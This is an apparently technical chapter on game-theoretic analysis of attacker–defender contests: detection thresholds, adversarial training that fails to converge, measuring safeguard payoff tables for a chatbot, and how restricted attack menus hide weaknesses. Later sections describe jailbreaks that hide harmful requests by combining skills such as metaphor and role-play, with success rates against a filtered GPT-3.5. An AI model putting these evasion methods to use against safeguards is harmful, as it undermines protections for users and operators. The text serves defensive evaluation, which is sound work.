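
### What a hard threshold can break

Many detectors produce discontinuous payoffs. Suppose the attacker chooses a strength *a* and the defender a threshold *t*, both between 0 and 1, and the detector blocks every attack with *a* ≥ *t*. If an attack gets through, the attacker gains *a* and the defender loses *a*. The defender also loses 0.3(1 − *t*) to false alarms, a loss that grows as *t* falls.

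Against a threshold of 0.5, the attacker has no strongest attack below 0.5 to choose, because 0.499 is better than 0.49, 0.4999 is better than 0.499, and so on. If the detector instead blocks only attacks with *a* > *t*, the attacker's best response is 0.5. But then the defender has no best response to an attack of 0.5, because he wants the highest threshold below 0.5, and there is no such threshold.

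If both scales are rounded to hundredths, best responses exist again, but the alternating loop cycles under the original rule. From a threshold of 1, the attacker plays 0.99, the defender lowers the threshold to 0.99, the attacker plays 0.98, and so on. Once the attack has fallen to 0.23, the false alarms from blocking it would do slightly more harm than letting it through, so the defender returns to a threshold of 1. The cycle contains 77 attacks and 77 thresholds, and rounding to thousandths instead gives ten times as many of each.

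The game without rounding still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies:

- The attacker draws *a* between 0.036 and 1 with probability density 0.3/*a*.
- The defender sets *t* = 1 with probability 0.036, and otherwise draws *t* between 0.036 and 1 with density 0.036/*t*².

An attack of strength *a* in this range gets through with probability 0.036/*a*, so the attacker gains 0.036 on average whichever strength it picks. With a threshold of *t*, the defender loses 0.3(*t* − 0.036) to attacks and 0.3(1 − *t*) to false alarms, a total of 0.289 whatever *t* is. Options outside these ranges do no better, so neither side gains by changing. The game therefore still has an equilibrium, even though the jump in the payoff means there are no best responses to fixed choices.

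In other games, a jump can also remove the equilibrium. We can map the whole numbers from the first game to the points 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and add the endpoint 1 to make the set compact. If the endpoint loses to every other point, there is still no equilibrium, because a high enough point below 1 beats any mix almost every time. If the endpoint beats every other point, both players choosing it is an equilibrium, but the double oracle method may never find it. When the oracles always return the next point up, the points approach 1 while the gap stays at 2.

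An analyst can sometimes smooth out the jump in the payoff. In the classic Colonel Blotto game, two armies divide their forces between battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield however small its advantage. Adam and colleagues make the result rise gradually until the advantage reaches some margin *c*. This makes the payoff continuous, so their theorem applies for every positive *c*. In their tests, the speed of the method seemed to depend more on *c* than on the number of battlefields, and a small *c* may make the computation slow.

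### Adversarial training as the alternating loop

Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a neural network misclassify it. In *adversarial training*, a standard defence, the developer repeatedly finds the changes that most increase the current model's error and trains the model on the changed examples. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat this procedure as best-response iteration and show that it can fail to converge even for a very simple model.

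In their game, each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and several numerical features *x*ᵢ. The defender picks a weight *w*ᵢ for each feature and predicts the sign of the weighted sum *w*·*x*. The attacker, who knows the label, can shift each feature by at most ε in either direction. The attacker maximises, and the defender minimises, the expected value of

max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·(*x* + δ)) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

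where δ is the attacker's shift. The first term penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right, and the second penalises large weights. Given the label, the features are independent and feature *i* has mean *y*μᵢ.

A feature is *robust* if |μᵢ| > ε and *non-robust* otherwise. The attacker can push the average of a non-robust feature to zero, or past zero so that the feature points to the wrong label. The best attack on any weights shifts every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight.

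Consider a feature with mean 0.1 and an attack budget of 0.25. For examples labelled +1, the loop goes as follows:

1. The weight is positive, so the attacker subtracts 0.25. The mean becomes −0.15.
2. The defender trains on the shifted data, where the feature now points the other way, and learns a negative weight.
3. The attacker adds 0.25 to the original feature, and the mean becomes 0.35.
4. The defender learns a positive weight, and the loop returns to step 1.

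With no other features, no noise, and λ = 0.01, this feature's weight alternates between −6.67 and 2.86. The classifier with the negative weight misclassifies every unaltered example. For a robust feature with mean 0.5, the attacker can lower the mean no further than 0.25, so the weight stays positive.

With several features, the loop might in principle learn to ignore the non-robust ones. Balcan and colleagues give conditions under which it doesn't. One robust feature equals the label with probability *r* and its opposite otherwise, and *d* further features have positive means below ε. The weights never converge if

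*r* < 1 − max over *s* of [σ̄/(2‖μ + ε*s*‖) + λ/(4‖μ + ε*s*‖²) + σ̄/√(2λ)].

Here *s* gives the direction of each feature's shift (−1, 0 or 1), and σ̄ is an average of the features' standard deviations, weighted towards features with larger shifted means. The condition holds when the robust feature is not too reliable, the non-robust features are informative as a group, and the penalty λ is large enough compared with the noise. For example, with 10,000 non-robust features of mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.25 and λ = 20, the loop fails to converge whenever the robust feature is right less than about 74% of the time.

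The proof combines the sign changes with two lower bounds. A weight that changes sign or drops to zero moves by at least its own size. Under the condition above, the non-robust features always carry at least a fixed share of the total weight, and the total weight stays above a fixed positive value. The changes from one round to the next therefore can't shrink to zero.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which the defender puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. The classifier is the same in all equilibria, but the attacker's strategy can vary. In the example, the attacker can subtract 0.1 instead of 0.25, which gives the feature mean zero under both labels and makes it useless to the defender. Subtracting the full 0.25 does more damage to the current classifier, but it reverses the feature's correlation with the label, so the feature becomes informative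 again. The loop can even leave the equilibrium classifier after reaching it. When the weight is zero, every shift is equally good for the attacker, and the formula Balcan and colleagues use gives a shift of zero. The defender then trains on the original feature and gives it a positive weight again.

Training on old attacks as well as the latest one would help here. If the defender trains on a mixture with 70% of the examples shifted to a mean of −0.15 and 30% to 0.35, the overall mean and the best weight on this feature are both zero. Fictitious play builds up mixtures of this kind.

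Balcan and colleagues reach the equilibrium classifier directly with what they call *optimal adversarial training*. They insert the formula for the best attack into the defender's loss, which gives

max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x* + ε‖*w*‖₁),

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and minimise its expected value together with the penalty on large weights. The defender now takes into account how the attack will change with the weights. A weight of *w* > 0 on the example feature gains 0.1*w* from the feature but loses 0.25*w* to the attack, so zero is best. They prove that the method gives every non-robust feature zero weight.

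Their synthetic experiment used one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 non-robust features with mean 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. Ordinary adversarial training classified every unaltered test example correctly, but none of its predictions withstood the attack. The optimal version scored 70% on both measures, as expected from a classifier that relies on the robust feature. Their penalty of λ = 0.01 is far too small to meet the theorem's condition, whose right-hand side is negative here. The loop's weights still kept fluctuating, which suggests that the problem is more common than the theorem's condition implies.

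They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with an attack budget of a quarter of the brightness scale. After ten rounds, the optimal version classified about 80% of the attacked test images correctly, compared with about 20% for ordinary adversarial training. The two did about equally well when the defender took only one small gradient step per round. The accuracy of ordinary adversarial training fell by 10% with a second step and by almost 20% with a third, so it performed worse as the defender came closer to an exact best response.

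There is no simple formula for the best attack on a deep network, and developers train these networks with approximate responses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adversarial training fails for them.

### Infinite spaces on which the loop converges

The alternating loop can also converge on an infinite space, even an unbounded one. Let the defender pick any real number *x* to minimise, and the attacker any real number *y* to maximise,

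½*x*² − ½*y*² + *cxy*.

The best responses are *x* = −*cy* and *y* = *cx*, so one full round turns *x* into −*c*²*x*. The only equilibrium is (0, 0) for every *c*. Starting from *x* = 1, the loop gives:

- −0.25, 0.06 and so on towards zero for *c* = 0.5
- −1, 1 and so on in a cycle for *c* = 1
- −4, 16 and so on without limit for *c* = 2

A map is a *contraction* if it brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Wang and Li (2020) give the general condition in *Improved Algorithms for Convex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. Suppose the payoff curves upwards in the defender's choice with strength at least *m*ₓ, and downwards in the attacker's with strength at least *m*ᵧ. Let *L* be the most that the slope one side faces can change per unit change in the other side's choice. The defender's best response then moves by at most *L*/*m*ₓ for each unit the attacker moves,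 and the attacker's by at most *L*/*m*ᵧ for each unit the defender moves. Each round of the loop multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most *L*²/(*m*ₓ*m*ᵧ), so the loop is a contraction and converges from any starting point if *L*² < *m*ₓ*m*ᵧ. In the example this means *c* < 1. If *L* is at most half of √(*m*ₓ*m*ᵧ), a limited number of gradient steps can replace each exact best response.

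For stronger interactions, Wang and Li add a *proximal* term, a penalty for moving far from a reference point. The penalty raises both curvatures, so the loop converges in the modified game. The method then moves the reference point and runs the loop again. In the example with *c* = 2, penalties of 2(*x* − *x*₀)² and 2(*y* − *y*₀)² raise both curvatures from 1 to 5, and the factor falls from 4 to 4/25. If the solution of each modified game becomes the next reference point, the distance to (0, 0) falls by 26% each time. Wang and Li's full method also uses momentum to converge faster.

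A payoff is *convex–concave* if it is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, with no minimum curvature required. On compact convex sets, such a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. The players' average choices under no-regret methods also approach an equilibrium, and the players can use these averages directly instead of drawing past choices at random. *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (2025) studies learners who take turns and measures their *alternating regret*, which counts each of the opponent's choices twice, once against the learner's choice before responding and once against the learner's choice after. The average alternating regret, which bounds the equilibrium error in a zero-sum game, can fall faster than the usual 1/√*T*. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) identifies the best rates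 that any method can guarantee against every opponent.

The loss in Balcan and colleagues' linear game is convex in both the weights and the attacker's shift, so the game isn't convex–concave and these results don't apply to it. An attacker maximises a convex loss by shifting as far as the budget allows, which is why the best attack jumps from one extreme to the other when a weight changes sign.

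### Gradual adjustment in an investment game

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which the attacker invests *a* in AI and the defender invests *d*. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*)],

where *q*₀ is the probability without any AI and *s* measures how much the defender's monitoring picks up. The function *h* rises with the attacker's investment, because AI makes attacks stronger. The function δ falls with it, because attackers also use AI to evade the defences. The attacker gets *Bq* minus a cost of *c*ₐ per unit of investment, and the defender loses *Vq* plus a cost of *c*_d per unit.

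The model sets no upper limit on investment, but costs limit it, as they did in the number game. A defender who spends more than *V* would do better to invest nothing, even if a breach were then certain. The best *d* is therefore at most *V*/*c*_d, and the best *a* is at most *B*/*c*ₐ.

In Bono's convergence theorem, each side moves continuously towards its current best response, at a speed equal to the remaining distance, instead of jumping to it. Bono proves that if the best responses are bounded and there is only one equilibrium, the investments converge to it from any starting point. The proof follows a small region of starting points in the plane of *a* and *d*. Each side's rate of change falls one-for-one as its own investment rises, and its target depends only on the other side's investment, so the area of the region shrinks at rate 2. The area inside a closed cycle would stay constant,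 so there can be no cycles. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, every bounded path must then converge to the equilibrium. This argument works only in two dimensions, so it doesn't cover a defender who divides the budget between a filter and monitoring.

Bono's proof that the equilibrium is unique has a gap. It substitutes the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then finds the best *a*. That calculation suits an attacker who moves first and expects the defender to react, but in a Nash equilibrium the attacker takes *d* as given. We can still show that all equilibria share the same *d*. Dividing the payoffs by *B* and *V* makes the game zero-sum apart from costs that depend only on a player's own choice. In a zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is also a best response to the opponent's strategy from any other, and the defender has only one best response to each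 attack because the defender's loss is strictly convex in *d*. The equilibrium is then unique if the attacker has only one best response to that *d*.

The theorem also doesn't cover players who move in discrete steps. In the quadratic example with *c* = 2, continuous adjustment converges, but full jumps to the best response diverge. If both sides simultaneously move 30% of the way to their best responses, the distance to equilibrium falls by about 8% per step, whereas at 50% it grows by 12%. For steps that cover a fraction η of the way, Bono gives a local convergence condition of η < 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ² is the absolute value of the product of the two best-response slopes at the equilibrium. When the slopes have opposite signs, as in this example, the correct limit is 2/(1 + ρ²), which is stricter if ρ is above 1. In Bono's simulations with 15% steps, the investments converged across a wide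 range of parameters.

### Which restriction secures which guarantee

The loop does not need a restricted strategy space to converge. It converges on the whole real line in the quadratic game with *c* = 0.5, yet it can cycle when each side has only three options. Most of the restrictions guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that some other method finds it.

| Restriction | What it secures in a zero-sum game | What can still go wrong |
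|---|---|---|
| Finite menus | A mixed equilibrium exists, and double oracle finds it exactly | The alternating loop can cycle |
| Compact sets only | Nothing on this list | Best responses and equilibria may not exist |
| Compact sets and continuous payoffs | Best responses and a mixed equilibrium exist, and double oracle reaches any positive gap in finitely many steps | The loop can cycle, and double oracle may never reach an exact equilibrium |
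| Compact convex sets and continuous convex–concave payoffs | A pure equilibrium exists, and the averages of no-regret methods approach equilibrium | The loop can cycle if the interaction is strong |
| Curvature that outweighs the interaction, *L*² < *m*ₓ*m*ᵧ | The loop converges to the only equilibrium, even on unbounded spaces | Nothing, if the best responses are exact |
| Parametric form: linear classifier | A formula for the best attack lets the defender compute the equilibrium classifier directly | The loop can keep changing the signs of the weights |
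| Parametric form: Bono's contest with one investment per side | Costs limit investment, and continuous adjustment converges if the equilibrium is unique | Large separate steps can overshoot |

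## Choosing the menu and what a restricted menu hides

An analyst can always compute an equilibrium when the menus of attacks and defences are finite, but someone must first choose the options and measure how often each attack succeeds against each defence. The equilibrium covers only the listed options and is based on estimated success rates.

### What a table costs to measure

Suppose the chatbot has eight safeguards with three settings each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. To fill in the table, the operator tries each attack family 200 times against each configuration and records the share of attempts that succeed. With 20 families, the full table would take about 26 million trials. If the operator picks 50 configurations, the table has 1,000 entries and takes 200,000 trials.

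The entries are still estimates. If an attack's true success rate is 10%, its measured rate over 200 trials has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Even an attack that fails in all 200 trials could have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could repeat it 100 times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

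*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys methods for games whose payoffs come from simulation. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if every entry in the measured payoff table is within ε of its true value, neither side can gain more than 2ε by leaving an equilibrium of that table. A standard bound in the survey guarantees, with 95% confidence, that all 1,000 entries are within 5 percentage points of their true values after about 2,100 trials per attack-defence pair, but only within 16 points after 200. Measured success rates vary less from sample to sample when the true rates are low, so if no true rate exceeds 10%, a bound that uses this fact needs only about 900 trials per pair for 5-point accuracy.

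These guarantees are conservative. In tests on synthetic games in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019), estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted. The operator can also estimate the error from the data by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the recorded results, building a new table from them, and checking how much either side could gain by leaving the chosen mix. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, with 20 samples per entry and payoffs that range over 28 points, the bound calculated in advance guaranteed an accuracy of only 5.63 points. The gain from leaving the computed equilibrium was at most 0.72 in 95% of the bootstrapped tables, and its true value was 0.01.

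Checking a proposed equilibrium takes fewer trials than filling in the whole table, because it needs only the entries in the rows and columns that the equilibrium uses. If the equilibrium mixes three families and three configurations from the 20-by-50 table, that is 201 entries instead of 1,000, although the operator may need other entries to find the equilibrium in the first place. The operator can also save trials by testing every configuration on the same requests, which reduces the effect of luck. In a study of a simulated supply chain, where each run took seven hours of computing time, correcting the results for the level of customer demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half.

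### False best responses and false cycles

A best response depends on which entry is highest or lowest, so small errors can change it. Suppose two configurations have true rates of 10% and 12% against the same family. After 200 trials per configuration, the worse one looks better about a quarter of the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty takes about 1,300 trials per configuration.

The problem grows with the size of the menu. If 50 configurations all have a true rate of 10% against some family, the lowest measured rate will be about 5.5% on average. The operator would then pick a configuration that is no better than the others and expect it to nearly halve the number of successful attacks. Measuring the chosen configuration with fresh trials corrects the estimate.

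Noise can also create cycles. In a ten-by-ten table where every true rate is 10%, every pair is an equilibrium, but the measured table is a random zero-sum game. Ignoring ties, the alternating loop almost always cycles in such games. The cycle would probably disappear if the operator repeated the measurements. Noise can also hide a true cycle.

False equilibria are possible too. Wellman and colleagues simulated 100 random auction games, each with 27 combinations of pure strategies. They found many false equilibria with 100 samples per combination, but these steadily disappeared as they increased the number of samples to 1,000.

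Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give a number of trials sufficient to make every best response correct at a chosen confidence level. This number grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. For the 20-by-50 table and 95% confidence, about 9,000 trials per pair are enough if the smallest difference is 5 points, and about 56,000 if it is 2 points. Because analysts rarely know these differences in advance, Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive method, which stops testing a pair of options once their confidence intervals no longer overlap. If two options are exactly equal, no method of this kind is guaranteed to stop.

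The operator doesn't need every comparison to be right, because picking the worse of two configurations whose rates differ by half a point hardly affects the result. A sensible rule is to switch configurations only when the measured gain is clearly larger than the noise.

### How analysts build menus

An attack can be worded in countless ways, so analysts group attacks into families and usually record each family's average success rate across the examples they tested. This average can hide a strong attack. Suppose a family has ten wordings, nine of which succeed against D1 5% of the time and one 55% of the time. The table would list the family at 10%, but an attacker who has found the strongest wording would succeed 55% of the time.

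Recording the best wording's success rate for each configuration can cause the opposite error. Suppose one wording succeeds at a rate of 0.5 against D1 and 0.1 against D2, and another at 0.1 against D1 and 0.5 against D2. Averaging the two wordings gives 0.3 against each configuration, so D1 alone looks as good as any mix, even though the first wording succeeds at 0.5 against it. Taking the maximum gives 0.5 against each configuration, so the attack also appears to succeed at 0.5 against an equal mix of D1 and D2. But the attacker has to choose a wording without knowing which configuration the defender has drawn, and each wording succeeds at only 0.3 against the equal mix. Treating the two wordings as separate families gives the right answer but adds another row to measure.

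Analysts also shorten menus by dropping dominated options. This is safe if the option is dominated in the full game, but not if it is dominated only against the opponent's current menu. For example, A4 succeeds at a rate of 0.9 against D1 and 0.2 against D2 and D3. If the defender's menu contains only D2 and D3, A1 dominates A4 because it succeeds at rates of 0.6 and 0.3 against them. An analyst who deletes A4 for this reason and later adds D1 to the defender's menu will miss the best attack on D1.

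For a safeguard with a continuous setting, such as a detection threshold, the analyst has to pick a few values. Kroer and Sandholm, in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, note that people usually do this by rules of thumb, with no bound on the loss of quality. A fine grid guarantees a small error only if success rates change gradually with the setting, which they don't at a hard threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.6 lets through an attack of strength 0.59, but if the menu contains only strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the strongest attack that appears to get through is 0.5.

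Poker programs have a similar problem with bet sizes. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that represents only a few sizes and might treat a bet of five chips as a bet of four. The program then gets the pot size wrong, and opponents can deliberately choose bets that cause this error.

Search, as in the double oracle method, can find options the analyst did not think to list. With 6,561 configurations, the defender could also start from the current one and change one safeguard at a time, which gives 16 alternatives. Testing these against a mix of five attack families, at 200 trials per pair, takes 16,000 trials. This kind of search needs relatively few trials, but it can stop at a configuration that no single change improves, even if changing two safeguards together would improve it.

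### Which way the error goes

Let *A* and *D* be the full sets of attacks and defences, and *A*′ and *D*′ the menus. Write *v*(*A*, *D*) for the value of the game, which is the maximum over the attacker's mixes of the minimum over the defender's mixes. Leaving measurement error aside:

- Cutting only the attacker's menu takes the maximum over fewer mixes, so *v*(*A*′, *D*) ≤ *v*(*A*, *D*). The analysis understates attack success or gets it right.
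- Cutting only the defender's menu takes the minimum over fewer mixes, so *v*(*A*, *D*′) ≥ *v*(*A*, *D*). The analysis overstates attack success or gets it right.
- Cutting both has two opposite effects, so the result can be too high or too low.

For example, leaving out A4 lowers the value from 0.359 to 0.333. In the double oracle run on the three-by-three table, leaving out D2 raised the value from 0.333 to 0.413, and cutting both menus gave 0.6 in one iteration and 0.243 in the next.

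The computed value *v*(*A*′, *D*′) can understate the true worst case of the defence that the operator deploys, and it cannot overstate it. The defender's equilibrium mix holds every attack on the menu to that value or less, but an omitted attack may do better. If only the defender's menu is incomplete, the value is exactly right for the chosen mix, and the operator merely misses a better defence. Wellman and colleagues state a more general version that also covers games that are not zero-sum. If a pair of strategies stays fixed while the menus grow, the most that a player could gain by leaving it never falls.

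### How a larger menu can make the defence worse

Suppose the attacker's menu contains A1, A2 and A3, but not A4. The defender has D1, D2 and D3 and adds a new configuration, D4. This is not the D4 that refused every request. It holds each listed attack to 0.2 but concedes 0.95 to A4:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A2** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
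| **A3** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **A4** (omitted) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Before D4 was added, the defender mixed the other defences equally. Now D4 alone is optimal, because an attacker who mixes A1, A2 and A3 equally gets 0.2 against D4 and 1/3 against each of the others. The computed success rate falls from 0.333 to 0.2, while the true worst case rises from 0.433 to 0.95.

| Attacker's menu | Defender's menu | Equilibrium defence | Computed rate | True worst case |
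|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A3 | D1–D3 | equal mix | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| A1–A3 | D1–D4 | D4 alone | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| A1–A4 | D1–D3 | D1 23%, D2 35%, D3 43% | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| A1–A4 | D1–D4 | D1 23%, D2 35%, D3 43% | 0.359 | 0.359 |

With A4 on the menu, the defender doesn't use D4, because the attacker's equilibrium mix would get 0.39 against it, compared with 0.359 against the other three. D4 looked good only because the menu lacked the attack that defeats it. This resembles overfitting, since a longer list of configurations gives the operator more chances to find one that happens to suit the attacks in the table.

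Adding a real attack to the attacker's menu can also harm the defender. In an example by Waugh and colleagues, one player has two options and the opponent has four. We can read them as two configurations and four attacks, with payoffs that measure how well the defence does:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Configuration 1** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Configuration 2** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

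In the full game, the defender uses configuration 2 with probability 8/9 and guarantees a payoff of 5.33. If the analyst lists only attacks a and b, every mix with at least 5/8 on configuration 2 is optimal, and each of these mixes guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. If the analyst then adds c, the only optimal mix puts 6/11 on configuration 2 and guarantees only 3.27 in the full game. The defender moves towards configuration 1 because that configuration does well against c, but attack d, which the analyst still hasn't listed, defeats it completely.

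### Larger menus in poker

Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards that is small enough to solve exactly. Programs for larger poker games usually treat similar hands as identical, or allow only a few bet sizes, and then solve the simplified game. Waugh and colleagues did this with Leduc Hold'em and measured how much an opponent who knows the first player's strategy can gain in the full game compared with equilibrium play. They reported this gain, the first player's *exploitability*, in thousandths of a bet per hand.

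| Simplification, the same for both players | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king all treated alike | 755.8 |
| King separate, jack and queen treated alike | 272.2 |
| All three cards separate | 359.9 |
| All-in bets only | 238.0 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets | 373.3 |
| Half-pot, pot-sized, double-pot and all-in bets | 94.0 |

The first three rows cover the version with fixed bets, and the last three cover the version with variable bets. In the fixed-bet version, even separating all three cards does not restore the full game, because the programs still simplify the shared card. More detail does not always help. At the middle step, the strategy became more exploitable in both versions, after separating the jack from the queen in the fixed-bet version and after adding pot-sized bets in the variable-bet version.

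A simplified game can have several equilibria of different quality, but the solver's choice among them does not explain this result. Even the best equilibrium with all three cards separate had an exploitability of 357.7, well above the 272.2 for the simpler game. Waugh and colleagues did not design the game to produce this effect, and they expect it to be common in larger poker games too. However, the menu with four bet sizes did much better than the smaller ones. Waugh and colleagues also note that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest simplified game had won the annual computer poker competition each year. A larger menu may therefore be a reasonable choice, but the operator still has to test the resulting defence.

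The effect cannot occur if the opponent is unrestricted, because the player then minimises the true worst case and a longer menu only adds ways to do so. When the opponent could use the full game, separating the king lowered exploitability from 219.3 to 69.0, and separating all three cards lowered it to 55.2. In the D4 example, leaving the opponent unrestricted corresponds to including A4 from the start.

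The double oracle method can run into the same problem before it finishes. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a game in which each player begins with one option and adds a second that beats it. Both then switch entirely to the second option, which loses more heavily to a third not yet on the menus, and the players' total exploitability rises from 2 to 4. McAleer and colleagues propose solving a separate game for each player, in which only that player is limited to the menu, and prove that total exploitability then never rises from one iteration to the next. In the example, each player mixes the first two options and total exploitability falls to 4/3. However, solving a game with an unrestricted opponent can be infeasible when the full set of options is large.

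### Attacks composed from skills

No menu can contain every attack if attackers can keep combining known ones. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who hides a harmful request by combining *k* skills, such as metaphor and role-play, from a fixed list. The number of combinations, *N*, grows quickly with *k*. Ten skills give 10 combinations of one skill, 45 of two and 120 of three.

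The defender has a budget *c* to divide among the combinations. In the basic version, the probability of detecting a combination equals the effort spent on it, up to 1. An attacker who knows the allocation picks the combination with the least effort, so the defender does best to spend *c*/*N* on each of the *N* combinations. With one type of harmful request, the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − *c*/*N*. For a budget of 5, this probability is 0.5 with single skills, 0.89 with pairs and 0.96 with triples.

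If there are several types of request and type *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, the equilibrium success rate is

1 − (*c*/*N*) max *p*ᵢ.

Raising the detection probability by *a* for every combination of one request type uses *Na* of the budget and stops an extra share *p*ᵢ*a* of all attacks. The defender therefore puts the whole budget into the most common type and leaves the others undefended.

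This result depends on strong assumptions. The budget stays fixed as the number of combinations grows, and effort on one combination does nothing against any other. Every undetected attack also counts as a full success, even if the request is so well hidden that the answer is useless. If effort on one combination worked equally well against all, one unit of effort would stop every attack for a given type of request, however many combinations there were. Real safeguards probably lie between these extremes, since a filter that recognises role-play should catch at least some requests that combine it with metaphor.

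Wu and colleagues also analyse a case in which combining more skills makes the answers less useful. If usefulness falls towards zero as the number of skills grows, the attacker does best with a limited number, so the defender can concentrate on combinations of moderate length. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, the conference version, still concludes that attackers can often create many more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor.

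In the experiments, the attacker first probed a model with different combinations and then concentrated on the weak points. Against GPT-3.5 with a filter, the share of attempts that got through and gave some help rose from 0.20 with two skills to 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten. With pairs of skills it was 0.50. We would expect the share to rise when an attacker's menu grows and the defence stays the same, but these results don't confirm the formula. If we choose the budget to match the result for two skills, the formula predicts 0.68 for five and 0.84 for ten. The experiments also left the defence unchanged, whereas the formula assumes that the defender divides the budget optimally for each menu.

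Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker about which combinations work. For example, the system could appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. If all attackers then choose the same false weak point, the defender can guard that combination alone. With ten equally common request types and a budget of 5, attack success falls to 0.5 regardless of how many combinations exist, compared with 0.99 for pairs of skills without deception. This depends on attackers not noticing that the answers are useless, because an attacker who checks them would soon try other combinations.

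### Testing a defence beyond its menu

An operator can look for missing attacks by leaving some known families out when choosing the defence, then testing the defence against them. For example, an operator might use A1 and A2 to choose among D1, D2 and D3, and hold back A3. The equilibrium mix uses D1 about 71% of the time and D2 otherwise, with a computed attack success rate of 0.243. A3 succeeds at a rate of 0.514 against this mix, a clear sign that the defence fits the listed attacks too closely.

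The test can also give false reassurance. If the defender's menu includes D4, the operator chooses D4 whichever of A1, A2 and A3 is held back, and the held-back family succeeds only 20% of the time. D4 therefore passes all three tests, although A4 would succeed against it 95% of the time. Results on a held-out family are informative only about attacks that resemble that family.

The operator should also hold back whole families of attacks rather than individual trials. If wordings of the same attack appear in both sets, the test mostly measures whether the defence recognises an attack already on the menu. Once the operator changes the defence because of the results, the held-back families become part of the menu, so the next test needs new ones.

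Adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks. The operator should therefore hold the chosen configuration or mix constant while testers search for new attacks on it. For D4, finding A4 would raise the known worst case from 0.2 to 0.95. The testers should measure the best attack again with fresh trials, because the highest of many noisy success rates is probably higher than that attack's true rate.

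Like any approximate oracle, a search that finds no better attack gives an upper limit on attack success only if the testers know the search's largest possible error. Otherwise, the result is evidence about attackers with skills and resources similar to the testers', and someone with more time may still find a better attack.

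## When the defender must commit first

Every method so far searches for a Nash equilibrium, in which each side takes the other's strategy as given. But attackers often study a defence before they attack it, so the defender's choice influences which attack they choose. The alternating loop ignores this influence, so it can converge quickly and still leave the defender much worse off than necessary.

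### A loop that stops in the wrong place

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. The defender picks the row, the attacker picks the column, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

This can describe a company with enough staff to watch only one of two systems. The company watches either its public website (*a*) or its payment system (*b*), and watching the payment system costs 1 more. The attacker targets either the payment system (*c*) or the website (*d*), and gains 1 if nobody is watching that system. Any attack on the payment system, successful or not, forces the company to suspend payments, so it costs the company 2 more than an attack on the website.

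The defender gets 1 more from *a* than from *b*, whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best response to *a* is *c*, so the loop soon stops at (*a*, *c*), where the defender gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so fictitious play and double oracle also converge to it.

Suppose the defender commits to *b* and the attacker can see this. The attacker responds with *d*, and the defender gets 2. The defender can do better by mixing. If the defender plays *b* with probability *q*, the attacker expects 1 − *q* from *c* and *q* from *d*, so the attacker prefers *d* when *q* is above 1/2. The defender then gets 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*.

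At exactly *q* = 1/2, the attacker is indifferent between *c* and *d*. The defender gets 2.5 if the attacker chooses *d*, but only 0.5 if he chooses *c*. The defender can avoid this risk by playing *b* slightly more often. Conitzer (2016) calculates in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that *q* = 0.51 makes *d* strictly better for the attacker and still earns the defender 2.49.

The loop never finds this because it evaluates *b* against a fixed attack. Watching the payment system then only adds cost, because its benefit comes from driving the attacker to the website.

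This works only if the commitment is binding or the attacker can check it. Conitzer points out that a defender who has only promised to play *b* would gain 1 by switching back to *a*, and an attacker who expects the switch will play *c*.

### Stackelberg equilibrium and how to compute it

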